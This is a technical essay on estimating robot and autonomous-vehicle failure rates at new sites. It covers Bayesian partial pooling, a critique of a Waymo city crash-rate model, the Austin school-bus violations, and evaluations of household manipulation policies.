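Engineers used this approach long before modern software made the calculations easy. Kaplan described a two-stage Bayesian procedure for failure rates in 1983, and US utilities applied it in risk assessments of their plants. He replaced the continuous distributions with a limited set of values so that he could use sums instead of integrals. An alternative, which Kelly and Atwood call parametric empirical Bayes, finds the single best-fitting a and b, as in the example above, and then treats them as known. A full hierarchical model instead gives a and b their own distribution, called a hyperprior, and averages over it.

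Some quantities can be common to all sites while others vary. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker, 2021) describes earlier forecasts of cracked tubes in nuclear steam generators. So few tubes had failed that the analysts merged data from many plants and assumed that the parameter controlling how the failure rate changes with age was known and the same at every plant. For hard drives, Lewis-Beck and colleagues assume that early failures follow one distribution in all drive models, but let the proportion of defective drives and the pattern of wear vary by model. A robot operator could use one rate for crashes in software that every site runs, and a separate, partially pooled rate at each site for robots getting stuck.

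### What a new site can expect

Take a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 2 days for the STRANDS robots. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 interruptions per day, close to the mean of 0.49 and standard deviation of 0.43 across the four deployments. The estimates for 2015 are then

care home: (1 + 5)/(2 + 27.3) = 0.205 per day

office: (1 + 2)/(2 + 35.1) = 0.081 per day

Both estimates are somewhat above the sites' own rates, because the mean includes the poor results of 2014. The correction is small because it adds only two imaginary days to about a month of real ones. The 95% ranges are 0.075 to 0.40 for the care home and 0.017 to 0.19 for the office.

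A third building has no record, so its rate could fall anywhere in the gamma distribution. The 95% range is 0.013 to 1.84 interruptions per day, or from one every eleven weeks to nearly two a day. For a new site's first 30 days, the expected range is 0 to 57 interruptions. Full pooling of the 2015 data would give a much narrower range of 0.045 to 0.23 per day, but only because full pooling assumes that the new building has exactly the same rate as the old ones.

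Sobi had four interruptions in 12 days, or 0.33 per day, which is well within the wider range and above the narrower one. This is only a loose check because Sobi is a different robot with different software.

Running the robots for longer in Vienna and Tewkesbury would not narrow the range for a third building. With ten times as many days and interruptions, the care home's range would shrink to 0.14 to 0.24 interruptions per day, but the range for a third building would stay at 0.013 to 1.84, because that uncertainty comes from how much buildings differ.

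A short trial at the new building helps much more. After 10 days without an interruption, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.083 interruptions per day, and the top of the range falls from 1.84 to 0.31. If the robot has five interruptions in those 10 days, the estimate stays at 0.5, but most of the evidence for it now comes from the new building.

The forecast also treats the new building as exchangeable with the old ones. An operator who knows that the new building is another care home could give the Vienna record more weight. Researchers have done this for driverless cars by measuring how similar cities are.

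### When two sites have to reveal how sites vary

The range for a new site depends on the gamma distribution, and two sites give very little information about that distribution. This is the main objection to partial pooling in robotics, where few organizations have comparable data from even five buildings.

We can see the problem by changing the distribution. The second and third rows of the table below both use a mean of 0.11 interruptions per day, which matches the pooled rate for 2015 alone, but assume different amounts of variation between sites.

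| Gamma distribution | Care home 2015 | Office 2015 | 95% range for a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1, rate 2 days | 0.205 | 0.081 | 0.013–1.84 |
| Shape 1, rate 9 days | 0.165 | 0.068 | 0.003–0.41 |
| Shape 4, rate 36 days | 0.142 | 0.084 | 0.030–0.24 |

The estimates for the known sites change by less than a third, but the top of the range for a new site changes by a factor of almost eight. The data are not enough to determine which row is right. The 2015 counts are only 1.8 times as probable under the third row as under the second, and barely more probable under full pooling than under the third. All three fit the seven interruptions tolerably well.

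Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003) make the objection precise in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, their review of a German database of nuclear plant failures. Longer observation gives a more exact rate for each plant but doesn't add plants. With about ten plants, the hyperprior still influences the result however long the plants run. If the analyst fixes the parameters of the gamma distribution in advance, as in each row of the table, the other plants' data don't affect a plant's estimate. Likewise, data from the care home don't affect the office's estimate, or vice versa, unless the analyst used both sites to choose the fixed values.

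They also calculate how much the choice of hyperprior affects the estimated failure rate. For three sets of plant data, they apply four versions of a standard rule for choosing an uninformative hyperprior and report the 95th percentile of the resulting failure rate. The highest of the four results is 20% above the lowest with 12 plants and 18 failures, 67% above it with six plants and four failures, and 3.2 times the lowest with three plants and one failure. Bunea and colleagues consider only two of the four versions sound, but even those two differ by a factor of 1.7 for three plants. The smaller sets also have fewer failures, so not all of the increase in the gap comes from the number of plants.

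Vaurio's simpler method avoids the hyperprior by matching the gamma distribution to the mean and variance of the plants' observed rates. It does not work with only two plants, or when no plant has had a failure. It can also underestimate the failure rate of a plant with a low observed rate when the others have high ones.

The analyst also has to assume a shape for the distribution. Bunea and colleagues find that the likelihood has no peak with a gamma distribution, so the analyst has to limit the possible values of a and b, and different cut-offs can change the results by a factor of five. With a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, the likelihood did have a peak in their data and the cut-off was unimportant. Bunea, Cooke and colleagues try to do without a fixed shape in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*.

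The choice of distribution matters most when sites differ greatly. For the power supply data, Kelly and Atwood get a 90% range for a new source of 0.02 to 0.20 losses per year with a gamma distribution and 0.02 to 0.24 with a lognormal one. For digital control equipment, where failure rates varied by orders of magnitude, the mean rose from 0.09 to 1.1 when they switched to a lognormal distribution with a wide hyperprior, while the median fell only from 0.011 to 0.007 and the 95th percentile rose only from 0.43 to 0.55.

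They suggest that the median may represent such data better than the mean. The median reasonably describes a typical site, but it could mislead an operator who is about to open twenty. The expected total number of failures across those sites is twenty times the mean, and a few very bad sites may account for most of it. When the mean depends this heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, the operator would do better to plan for the 95th percentile at each site and treat the total as unknown.

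Partial pooling is criticised for relying on a prior, but the alternatives rely on one too. Full pooling assumes that sites do not differ at all, and using only local data assumes that other sites are irrelevant. With two sites, neither assumption has better support than moderate variation between sites, and both leave the choice of prior unstated. Kelly and Atwood advise analysts to use a hyperprior wide enough to include plausible amounts of variation, and not to derive it from the data they are about to analyse. An earlier study of the digital equipment did derive it from the same data, and obtained a mean of 0.29 instead of 1.1.

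By that standard, the gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 2 days is questionable, because it roughly matches the four STRANDS deployments and is then used to analyse two of them. This does little harm to the estimates for those two. For the new site, an operator could take the spread from other robots that have run in many buildings, or report the forecast under several distributions, as in the table. The choice of distribution matters only if the decision to deploy would differ between 0.24 and 1.84 interruptions per day, and in that case a two-week trial in the new building is likely to be more useful than a better prior.

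### Pooling across software versions

Between 2014 and 2015, the STRANDS team made its software much more robust. Components could start and stop without bringing down others, crashed programs restarted automatically, and a server tested the whole system on recorded data and in simulation. The combined rate for the two sites fell from 0.86 to 0.11 interruptions per day.

An analyst who carried the 2014 rate forward would have expected about 24 interruptions at the care home and 30 at the office in 2015, but there were 5 and 2. The homogeneity test could not have predicted this drop. The two sites had almost the same daily rate in 2014, and by any test the analyst could have pooled them. That agreement was evidence that the first version of the software failed equally often in both buildings, but it was not evidence about the second version, which was a different system.

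Merging both years is no better, because it gives 0.41 interruptions per day, about half the 2014 figure and nearly four times the 2015 figure. Partially pooling the four deployments as if they were four sites is also a mistake, because most of the variation between them comes from the software. The range of 0.013 to 1.84 for a new site has this flaw. Its upper end reflects crashes the team had already fixed, so it is probably too high for a third building that receives the 2015 software.

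The same mistake is dangerous when an update makes the robot worse. Suppose a new version goes into the Tewkesbury office and fails as often as the 2014 software did, with six interruptions in the first week. An analyst who starts from the 2015 estimate, which amounts to 3 interruptions in 37.1 days, gets

(3 + 6)/(37.1 + 7) = 0.20 per day

The long good record pulls this estimate down to less than a quarter of the true rate, which is about 0.86 per day. Counting the old record at a tenth of its size gives 6.3/10.7, or 0.59 per day, which is closer. But choosing the discount requires a judgement about how much the update changed, and the old failure data contain no information about that.

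In principle, the model could include versions as another stage, with each version having its own typical rate and sites varying around it. Kelly and Atwood note that the method is not limited to two stages, though analysts have rarely used more. With two versions and two sites, adding a stage would not solve the problem, because the estimated variation between versions would also depend on a prior.

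The rate may not have been constant within a single deployment. In 2014, the care home robot had 18 runs in 20.8 days, and one lasted 7.1 days. If interruptions had come at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one run that long would have been about 1.4%. For the longest run at the office that year, the chance is about 2.4%. The interruptions were probably bunched, perhaps because one unfixed bug stopped the robot repeatedly or because the team improved the software during the deployment. The longest runs in 2015 are consistent with a steady rate, but so would almost any pattern be, because there were only five runs at one site and two at the other.

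Bunched failures make the Poisson ranges too narrow, and when the failure rate falls during a deployment, its average predicts the next month poorly. *A Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Failure Count Data* (Cunha, 2025) extends the nuclear method to failure rates that change over time. To use such a model, an operator needs the date of every interruption and software change, not just each site's totals.

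## Driverless cars in four cities and the similarity of sites

Two buildings were too few to show how much a robot's failure rate varies between sites, and robot makers that publish comparable counts for more sites are hard to find. Better public data are available for driverless taxis. Operators in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also publishes the miles it drives in each city.

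In the preprint *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) estimates the crash rate an insurer should expect when Waymo enters a new city. The data cover 648 crashes over about 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026. The reported rates per million miles are 2.90 crashes in Phoenix, 6.98 in San Francisco, 7.23 in Los Angeles and 10.15 in Austin. If these rates are right, Austin's is 3.5 times Phoenix's, although about 99% of the crashes involved the same software version.

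### What the crash rates measure

A failure in these data is a reportable crash that happened while the automated driving system was engaged, whoever caused it. Many are minor, and in 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Jang compares the crash rate with the claim rate from an earlier insurance study, about 0.43 liability claims per million miles. The claim rate is less than a tenth of the crash rate because insurers record only the crashes that lead to a claim.

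The reporting rule changed on 16 June 2025, near the start of Jang's window. Operators no longer have to report a crash that injures nobody and causes $1,000 of damage or less, unless it involved a single vehicle or the automated car struck something. There may therefore be no record of a driver tapping the bumper of a stationary Waymo, though the operator must still report a Waymo tapping another car. Waymo (2025) explains in the release notes to its safety data that this rule prevents a comparison of its total crash rate with that of human drivers, because no record of human crashes follows the same rule. Comparing cities is still reasonable, because the same rule applies in all of them.

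The crash count may include driving that the mileage leaves out. Jang counts miles driven without a human driver, but mentions no filter that would remove crashes in cars with a safety driver. These reports can include many such crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) collected 828 crashes from all operators from 2021 to 2024, and only 456 or 576 of the cars were driverless, depending on the definition. Supervised testing alone could therefore raise the calculated rate in a city where Waymo does a lot of it.

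### Estimated miles

NHTSA's crash reports don't include mileage, so Jang estimated it from Waymo's published totals. Jang worked out how much of the driving fell within the window, then divided those miles among the cities by their shares of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. This assigns 40% of the miles to Phoenix and 6% to Austin.

Those shares describe Waymo's whole history, but the newer cities grew fastest during Jang's window. Waymo's city figures can be used to check the shares. EVMagz reported the totals up to June 2025, and Waymo has published them up to March 2026. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives each city's miles for nine months of the window.

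| City | Crashes | Jang's miles (millions) | Jang's rate | Miles, July–March (millions) | Recalculated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 37.2 | 6.8 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 34.2 | 3.9 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 35.4 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

The recalculated rates are upper limits, because they divide all the crashes in the window by only nine months of miles. Even so, Austin's rate drops by more than 40% and is no longer the highest. The ratio between the highest and lowest city rates falls from 3.5 to about 1.7.

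The cities' rates still differ with the recalculated miles, but much of the apparent variation came from the miles used as the denominator. The chi-squared statistic for equal rates is about 114 with Jang's miles and 28 with the recalculated ones, and chance alone would rarely take it above 7.8. Jang tests totals from 100 to 130 million miles, but changing the total changes every city's rate by the same proportion, so this test cannot reveal an error in each city's share of the miles.

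A robot operator who estimates operating hours at each site from the number of robots delivered there could make the same mistake. The error would look like a real difference between sites, and partial pooling would then give too wide a range for the failure rate at the next site.

### How much a city's own record counts

Insurers have combined local and general experience for a long time. The share they give to a site's own record is its credibility weight, Z, which plays the same part as the weight in the gamma-Poisson model used for the STRANDS robots. In the version that Jang applies to the city totals,

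Z = miles / (miles + K)

where K is the variance of the rates within a city, for one million miles of driving, divided by the variance between cities. If rates jump around within each city, K is large and local experience counts for little.

Phoenix has a weight of 0.455. Its estimate combines its own rate with the average for all four cities, 5.59:

0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37

Jang's weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city would need that much driving before its own record counted for half of its estimate, and none of the four has that much. The estimates for San Francisco (6.14), Los Angeles (6.11) and Austin (6.12) are almost identical. Austin's calculated rate was 45% higher than San Francisco's, but its estimate is slightly lower because its own record has a weight of only 0.115.

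Jang also derives a second formula, which works with the logarithms of the rates:

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

Here N is the number of crashes in the city and τ is the standard deviation of the log rates between cities. In Jang's fitted model, τ is 0.38. Austin had 74 crashes, so its weight is 10.7/11.7, or about 0.91, and its estimated rate is 9.6 crashes per million miles instead of 6.1.

The results are so far apart because the formulas use different amounts of variation within a city. The logarithmic formula assumes Poisson variation, under which a rate estimated from 74 crashes is accurate to within about 12%. The formula with K uses the variation Jang measured between cells, each covering one software version in one quarter of the year. Working back from K with the standard estimator, we find that this variation is roughly 25 times what Poisson variation would produce. If we use Poisson variation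 in the formula with K instead, K falls to about 0.7 million miles and Austin's weight becomes 0.91, as it is in the logarithmic formula.

A low weight is right if Austin's crash rate really changes that much between quarters or versions, because past rates would then predict future ones poorly. But if the scatter comes from assigning miles to the wrong cells, a low weight is wrong. A version with 1% of the crashes but a third of the assumed miles would look extremely safe, and the version with the other 99% would look dangerous. Jang does not explain how the miles were divided among versions, and Waymo publishes totals only by city.

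The recalculated mileage puts Austin's rate at 5.9 or less, so the low weight gave the better estimate. But it did this by moving a faulty figure towards the average, which would not have helped if Austin had really been dangerous.

### Measuring how similar two cities are

Ordinary credibility weights treat cities as exchangeable, so a newcomer such as Boston gets the average of all the others. An engineer might expect dense, walkable Boston to resemble San Francisco more than Phoenix. Jang turns this intuition into a number in four steps:

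1. Divide seven cities into 5,239 hexagons, each about 460 metres across, and describe each by its roads, intersections, traffic signals, population, commuting habits, land use and past fatal crashes.
2. Train a small neural network to convert each description into 32 numbers. Training pulls hexagons together if human drivers crash about equally often in them, and pushes others apart.
3. Average the hexagons in each city, weighted by area.
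4. Convert the distance d between two cities' averages into a similarity S = e^(−d²/2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical cities and close to 0 for very different ones.

A formula that converts distance into similarity in this way is called a kernel. The constant ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and Jang chooses it so that a pair of cities at the median distance scores 0.5. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, and Austin and Phoenix score 0.91. Los Angeles scores between 0.53 and 0.60 with each of San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin.

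The model then assumes that similar cities have similar crash rates. Let α be the logarithm of a city's rate relative to what the model would otherwise expect, and σ the typical size of α. If a new city has one neighbour, with similarity S and a known α, then

expected α for the new city = S × α of the neighbour

standard deviation = σ√(1 − S²)

San Francisco's rate of 6.98 crashes per million miles is 25% above the average of 5.59. With S = 0.87, the forecast for Boston is 21% above the average, or 6.8. With σ = 0.38, the 95% range is 4.7 to 9.8. Without a similar neighbour, the forecast would be 5.59, with a range of 2.7 to 11.8. With several neighbours, the calculation also allows for overlap between them. Austin and Phoenix are so alike by this measure that using both to forecast a new city's rate is little better than using either alone.

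Two choices in the method are questionable. Averaging by area gives a quiet suburb as much influence as a business district of the same size, even if the taxis spend most of their time in the business district. Weighting the hexagons by the miles driven in each would match the operational profile better. The network also learns similarity from a federal database of fatal crashes involving human drivers, but most of the crashes it has to predict are minor and involve an automated driver, whose weaknesses are very different from a human's.

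The fitted model also leaves almost nothing to borrow, because the estimated α is within 10% of zero for all four cities, including Phoenix, whose rate was about half the average. Other terms absorbed the differences between cities, including terms for six measured conditions such as the share of signalled intersections and the amount of rain. Data from four cities can hardly determine six coefficients, and none of the estimates is clearly different from zero.

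### Leaving out one city at a time

To test how well each model forecasts crashes in a new city, Jang fits it to three of the cities, forecasts the crashes in the fourth, and repeats this for every city. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual number of crashes, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Model | Total score for four cities |
|---|---|
| One common rate | −133.2 |
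| Exchangeable cities | −28.2 |
| Similarity from human crash rates only | −29.6 |
| Learned similarity | −30.2 |
| Similarity from raw measurements | −30.2 |

The common rate fails mainly because of Phoenix. The other three cities together had 7.4 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Phoenix would have had about 345 crashes, but it had 134. A model that assumes one rate everywhere gives a count that low almost no probability. A model that lets cities differ gives it a higher probability because its forecast is much wider, though its central forecast may be no closer.

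This comparison shows partial pooling outperforming full pooling, although Jang's abstract describes the weaker model as no pooling. A no-pooling model could not have been included, because it would give no forecast for a city with no data of its own.

The gap between the models' scores also depends on the mileage used. With the miles from July to March, the common-rate model's score improves from −133 to about −43. The other models' scores would change too, so −43 is not directly comparable with −28, but the case for letting the rate differ between cities is weaker than the table suggests.

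Learned similarity did no better than treating the cities as exchangeable, and Jang notes that the order of the four partial-pooling models changes between runs of the fitting software. Learned similarity did worst for Austin, scoring −9.8 against −8.2 for exchangeable cities. That is unsurprising, because the kernel rates Austin and Phoenix as the most similar of the four cities, while Jang's mileage figures give them the highest and lowest crash rates. The recalculated rates, 5.9 and 3.9, conflict much less with the kernel's rating. The mileage error may have hidden some value in the similarity scores, but only a new run with more accurate mileage could show whether it did.

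To find out how many cities a fair test would need, Jang simulated data in which crash rates follow the learned similarity. With four cities and 648 crashes, the method with the correct kernel usually beat the exchangeable model, but had no advantage in about a quarter of the simulations. More driving in the same four cities would not fix this, because the main uncertainty comes from which cities were sampled. With about twelve cities and 40 crashes in each, the test favoured the learned kernel over the one based on raw measurements 80% of the time.

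Twelve sites is an optimistic estimate because the simulation assumes that the learned similarity is correct. If it is only partly correct, its advantage is smaller and the test needs more sites. A robot maker with five customers therefore cannot expect to learn from its own failure data which measure of similarity works.

### Forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver

Jang uses the model to forecast crash rates for three cities for which it has no Waymo data. The median forecasts are 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 1.18 in Boston and 0.98 in Denver. All three are far below the lowest rate in the four known cities. Denver's 95% range, 0.20 to 3.9, is entirely below the four-city average.

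A term missing from Jang's formula for a new city, the software version effect, probably explains this. In the model, the logarithm of a city's crash rate is the sum of a baseline, the effects of measured conditions, a city effect, a version effect and an adjustment for each combination of city and version. For the version involved in 99% of the crashes, the version effect is 1.81, which multiplies the rate by e^1.81, or about 6.1. The fitted baseline is about 1.0 crash per million miles without this effect and 6.2 with it, and only the second figure is close to the data.

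Multiplying the medians by 6.1 gives roughly 4.2 for Miami, 7.2 for Boston and 6.0 for Denver, all within the range of the known cities. This is only a rough correction. The 95% ranges would also need recalculating and would probably narrow, because the data determine the sum of the baseline and the version effect much better than either one alone.

The model implies that the dominant version crashes 14 to 16 times as often per mile as either of the other two. Such a large difference is hard to believe between successive releases from one company, but it would appear if an analyst had assigned too many miles to the rare versions.

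An insurer who used the published forecasts would misread Waymo's early results in a new city. Jang considers zero, one or three crashes in Boston's first million miles, and treats three as a bad outcome that raises the estimate from 1.18 to 2.19. But three crashes in a million miles is about Phoenix's rate, the lowest of the four cities. A simple check against the known sites' rates would have caught the problem. The central estimate for a new site should fall within the range of those rates unless a named feature of the site explains why it does not.

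### Human drivers as a yardstick

An analyst could use human crash rates to measure how hard a city is to drive in, instead of comparing roads and intersections. Waymo compares its crashes that caused a reported injury with a human benchmark for each city. The benchmark weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the miles that Waymo drives there, which is the direct standardisation used earlier for the stowing robot. However, Waymo acknowledges that the traffic counts behind the benchmark are annual averages, so they do not separate rush hour from the middle of the night.

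The benchmark is designed to compare Waymo with people in the same places. To use it to transfer a rate between cities, we would have to assume that a city twice as dangerous for people is twice as dangerous for Waymo. We can test this assumption with the figures up to June 2026. For each city, the table gives one forecast that uses Waymo's combined rate in the other four cities, and another that scales the results from those cities by the human benchmark.

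| Injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Forecast, unscaled | Forecast, scaled by human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.82 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The unscaled forecast is closer in four of the five cities. Human crash rates vary by a factor of 3.4 and Waymo's by only 1.7, and cities with higher human rates do not consistently have higher Waymo rates. Scaling by the human rate would have nearly tripled the forecast for San Francisco without justification. But some of Waymo's counts are small. Austin's rate of 0.52 is based on 11 crashes, and three months earlier it was 0.70, the same as San Francisco's.

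How hard a city is for human drivers is a poor guide to Waymo's crash rate there, perhaps because Waymo avoids some types of crash much more than others. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same miles, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with about 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human ones. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was struck about eight times for every time it struck another vehicle. Busy crossings add a lot to San Francisco's human crash rate but little to Waymo's, which may depend more on the behaviour of drivers behind the car.

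The same caution applies to using worker accident rates to judge how dangerous a warehouse will be for a robot. A wheeled robot may easily cross a loading dock where people often trip, but have trouble in a quiet corridor with a glass wall.

Two systems can also have different crash rates in the same city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared several kinds of driving within San Francisco, excluding freeways. Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per million miles than human Uber drivers, while driverless cars from its competitor Cruise had more. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small for firm conclusions about safety, but one company's crash rate in the city would have been a poor predictor of the other's.

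### Checklists and discounted evidence

Engineers can also judge similarity by comparing sites against a list, such as the operational design domain of the sample warehouse robot or the service-history questions used in aviation. This comparison needs no failure data, so it works even with only two sites. The list can also include conditions the system is known to handle badly, such as glass doors, that a network trained on human accidents would miss. However, it shows only which conditions differ, not how much each difference changes the failure rate.

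A reasonable list of site features can leave out one that affects the failure rate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) classified by road type every stretch of two routes driven by a self-driving mail cart at the University of California, San Diego. Alleys and walkways without marked lanes, where the cart mixed with other traffic, made up 21.6% of one route and 57.7% of the other. Failures, meaning that the safety driver took over, happened every 414 metres in the summer and every 283 metres in the autumn. Paz and colleagues attribute the difference to students returning to campus. A comparison of road types would have missed this difference because it doesn't measure how busy the roads are.

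An engineer who has judged how similar two sites are can use a power prior to turn that judgement into a forecast. The prior raises the likelihood of the source data to a power a, which ranges from 0, which ignores the data, to 1, which uses them in full. For Poisson counts, this is the same as multiplying both the failures and the exposure by a. The earlier example of a bad update used a power prior with a = 0.1 when it counted the old STRANDS software's record at a tenth of its size.

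The difficulty is choosing a. The similarity model offers one way to do it. If San Francisco is the only source for Boston, the difference between the two cities' log rates has a variance of 2σ²(1 − S). Chance variation in San Francisco's N crashes adds about 1/N. The forecast is then worth as much as a local record containing

1 / (1/N + 2σ²(1 − S)) crashes

With σ = 0.38 and S = 0.87, San Francisco's 254 crashes count as about 24 crashes in Boston, so a = 0.095. If the cities had no similarity, the 254 crashes would count as only 3.4, and a would be 0.013.

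Suppose Boston then has three crashes in its first million miles. Its estimated crash rate is 6.1 per million miles with a = 0.095 and 4.3 with a = 0.013. With San Francisco's record at full weight, the estimate would be 6.9, and Boston's own record would barely affect it.

More driving in San Francisco would add little to the estimate for Boston. Even with an unlimited San Francisco record, which reduces the term 1/N to zero, the evidence would be equivalent to about 27 crashes in Boston, hardly more than now. If cars in Boston crashed at San Francisco's rate, they would record that many in less than 4 million miles.

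A power prior also discounts every part of the source record equally, which is a poor fit when two warehouses have identical aisles but very different crossings. Separate discounts for different contexts are better, if the records allow them. Estimating the discount *a* from the new site's own failures is rarely practical, because the discount matters most when that site has had almost no failures.

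### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. A letter from the Austin school district in NHTSA's investigation file lists 19 times a Waymo car illegally passed one of the district's buses since the start of the 2025–26 school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

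Passing a school bus without hitting anything is not a crash, so these events add nothing to Austin's crash rate. They also happen at particular times. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Over five school days, those hours add up to about a quarter of the week. Miles driven at night, at weekends or in the summer holidays provide almost no evidence about school buses, but they increase the denominator of a rate per mile.

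Even the miles driven in those hours are a rough measure of exposure, and the number of times a Waymo car encountered a stopped school bus would be the most useful one. The 19 violations would be a serious defect if there were 100 such encounters, but a failure rate of about one in 500 if there were 10,000. A city comparison that uses total miles cannot distinguish these cases. Jang's similarity scores would not help either, because they leave out bus routes and the time of day, and Jang accepts that they may miss hazards peculiar to automated cars.

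The repairs are hard to judge for the same reason. Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates had resolved the problem. Five of the 19 violations came in the two weeks or so after that, when the earlier average predicted three. Waymo still believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December it recalled the software of 3,067 cars, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, which is investigating an incident on 12 January and similar ones. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The count grew more slowly over the winter, but that period included the school holidays, so the slowdown alone does not show that the recall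 worked.

The recall covered far more cars than those in Austin, and NHTSA had opened its investigation after an incident in Georgia. The weakness was in the software, but the detailed count of violations came from a school district that kept its own record. A city with no reported violations may have had safer driving, fewer buses or no one keeping a record.

### What a comparison of robot sites needs

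For robots, the equivalent of a school bus might be a shift change, a weekly delivery of glossy packaging or a night cleaner who mops the crossings. A comparison between sites should name such events and include records that the four-city data lacked.

| Feature to record at every site | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hours, distance and tasks from the robot's own logs, by month and software version | Estimated exposure can look like a difference between sites |
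| The definition of a failure, the smallest event that staff must report, and who reports it | A site that records more events will appear worse |
| Whether a person supervised the robot | Supervised failures need supervised hours in the denominator |
| Time the robot spends in each context | Floor area is a poor substitute for where the robot works |
| Conditions present in this robot's past failures | Conditions that injure people may not be those that defeat the robot |
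| Events tied to a timetable, and the number of times the robot meets them | A site-wide rate can hide a high failure rate in a few hours of the week |

The operator should choose the features and their weights before looking at the new site's failures, because with few sites some feature will always separate the good ones from the bad. A company with twelve sites might be able to test one or two features by leaving out each site in turn. With four, it is safer to treat the sites as exchangeable, accept a wide forecast, and use the checklist to decide which conditions to test at the new site before the robot starts work.

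## Learned manipulation policies in new homes and laboratories

A company can test household robots in a few homes but may sell them for use in thousands, and it doesn't control the furniture, lighting or clutter in any of these homes. Some developers try to handle this variety by training a generalist policy, a single learned controller that carries out many tasks from natural-language instructions. In the tests below, a failure is an unfinished task, so the results measure usefulness rather than danger.

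### Three homes outside the training data

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model: a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained it on about 400 hours of housework by wheeled two-armed robots in about 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. They then tested it in three real homes that were absent from the training data.

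The robot attempted three tasks, which were also in the training data, and earned points for each step:

| Task | Steps that earn a point | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes in sink | Picking up each of four dishes; placing each in the sink | 8 |
| Item in drawer | Picking up the item; opening the drawer; putting the item in; closing the drawer | 4 |
| Laundry in basket | Picking up the garment; placing it in or on the basket; getting it fully inside | 3 |

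For each task in each home, Black and colleagues averaged the share of points the robot earned over ten trials. They found that the robot succeeded consistently in all three homes and that its scores in mock kitchens and bedrooms were representative of its scores in real ones.

The average share of points earned gives only a range for the failure rate. If a task has M points and the average score is s, the share of unfinished trials is between 1 − s and M(1 − s), up to a limit of 100%. An average of 90% on the drawer task could mean that the robot did everything in nine trials and nothing in the tenth, or that it left the drawer open in four trials out of ten. For the dishes, the same average is consistent with a failure rate of 10% to 80%.

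In some of their evaluations, Black and colleagues also excluded trials they had cancelled because of robot faults, time limits or other causes. Excluding them makes sense for comparing policies, since a broken motor is not the policy's fault. But a household would count those trials as failures, just as the care home had to count crashes in software that the STRANDS team had not written.

Some homes posed persistent problems, such as unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open. The robot will probably fail most of its ten trials on a stiff drawer, so those trials provide little information about any drawer other than that one.

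### More homes in the training data

To find out how much variety in training helps, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each was trained on the same number of distinct samples, so the versions with more locations had more varied data but not more of it. They tested every version in mock rooms new to the robot, on the three tasks above and on making a bed. Average scores generally rose with the number of locations.

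They also trained a version on data from the test rooms, and it scored about the same as the 104-location version. The difference between the two scores measures how much the robot's score drops because a room is new. However, a standard evaluation had only 40 trials per version. If single-trial scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 6.7 points, and a real drop of 10 points would usually go undetected.

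Performance depended on data from other robots and the web as well as on the number of homes. Versions trained without that data did much worse, even when their training included the test rooms. In another test, the robot had to pick out a named object from five on a counter. As the number of training locations grew, its success rate rose more slowly for objects from categories missing from training, such as funnels and pill bottles, than for objects from familiar categories. A home full of unusual objects may therefore be harder for the robot than its layout suggests.

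### The same test in a second laboratory

Another way to study transfer is to change only the site. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that any laboratory can build for about $1,050. A small robot arm works inside a lit box, and software overlays a reference image on the live camera view so that the user can position the camera and every object correctly. A calibration step corrects for differences between individual arms.

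Someone with no experience of the test then built a second copy at a different location. Huang and colleagues ran the same four policies on both copies, with five runs per task. The familiar tasks resembled those in the 500 training demonstrations, while the altered tasks changed features such as an object's colour.

| Policy | Familiar tasks, original | Familiar tasks, copy | Altered tasks, original | Altered tasks, copy |
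|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 7/25 | 8/25 | 3/15 | 3/15 |
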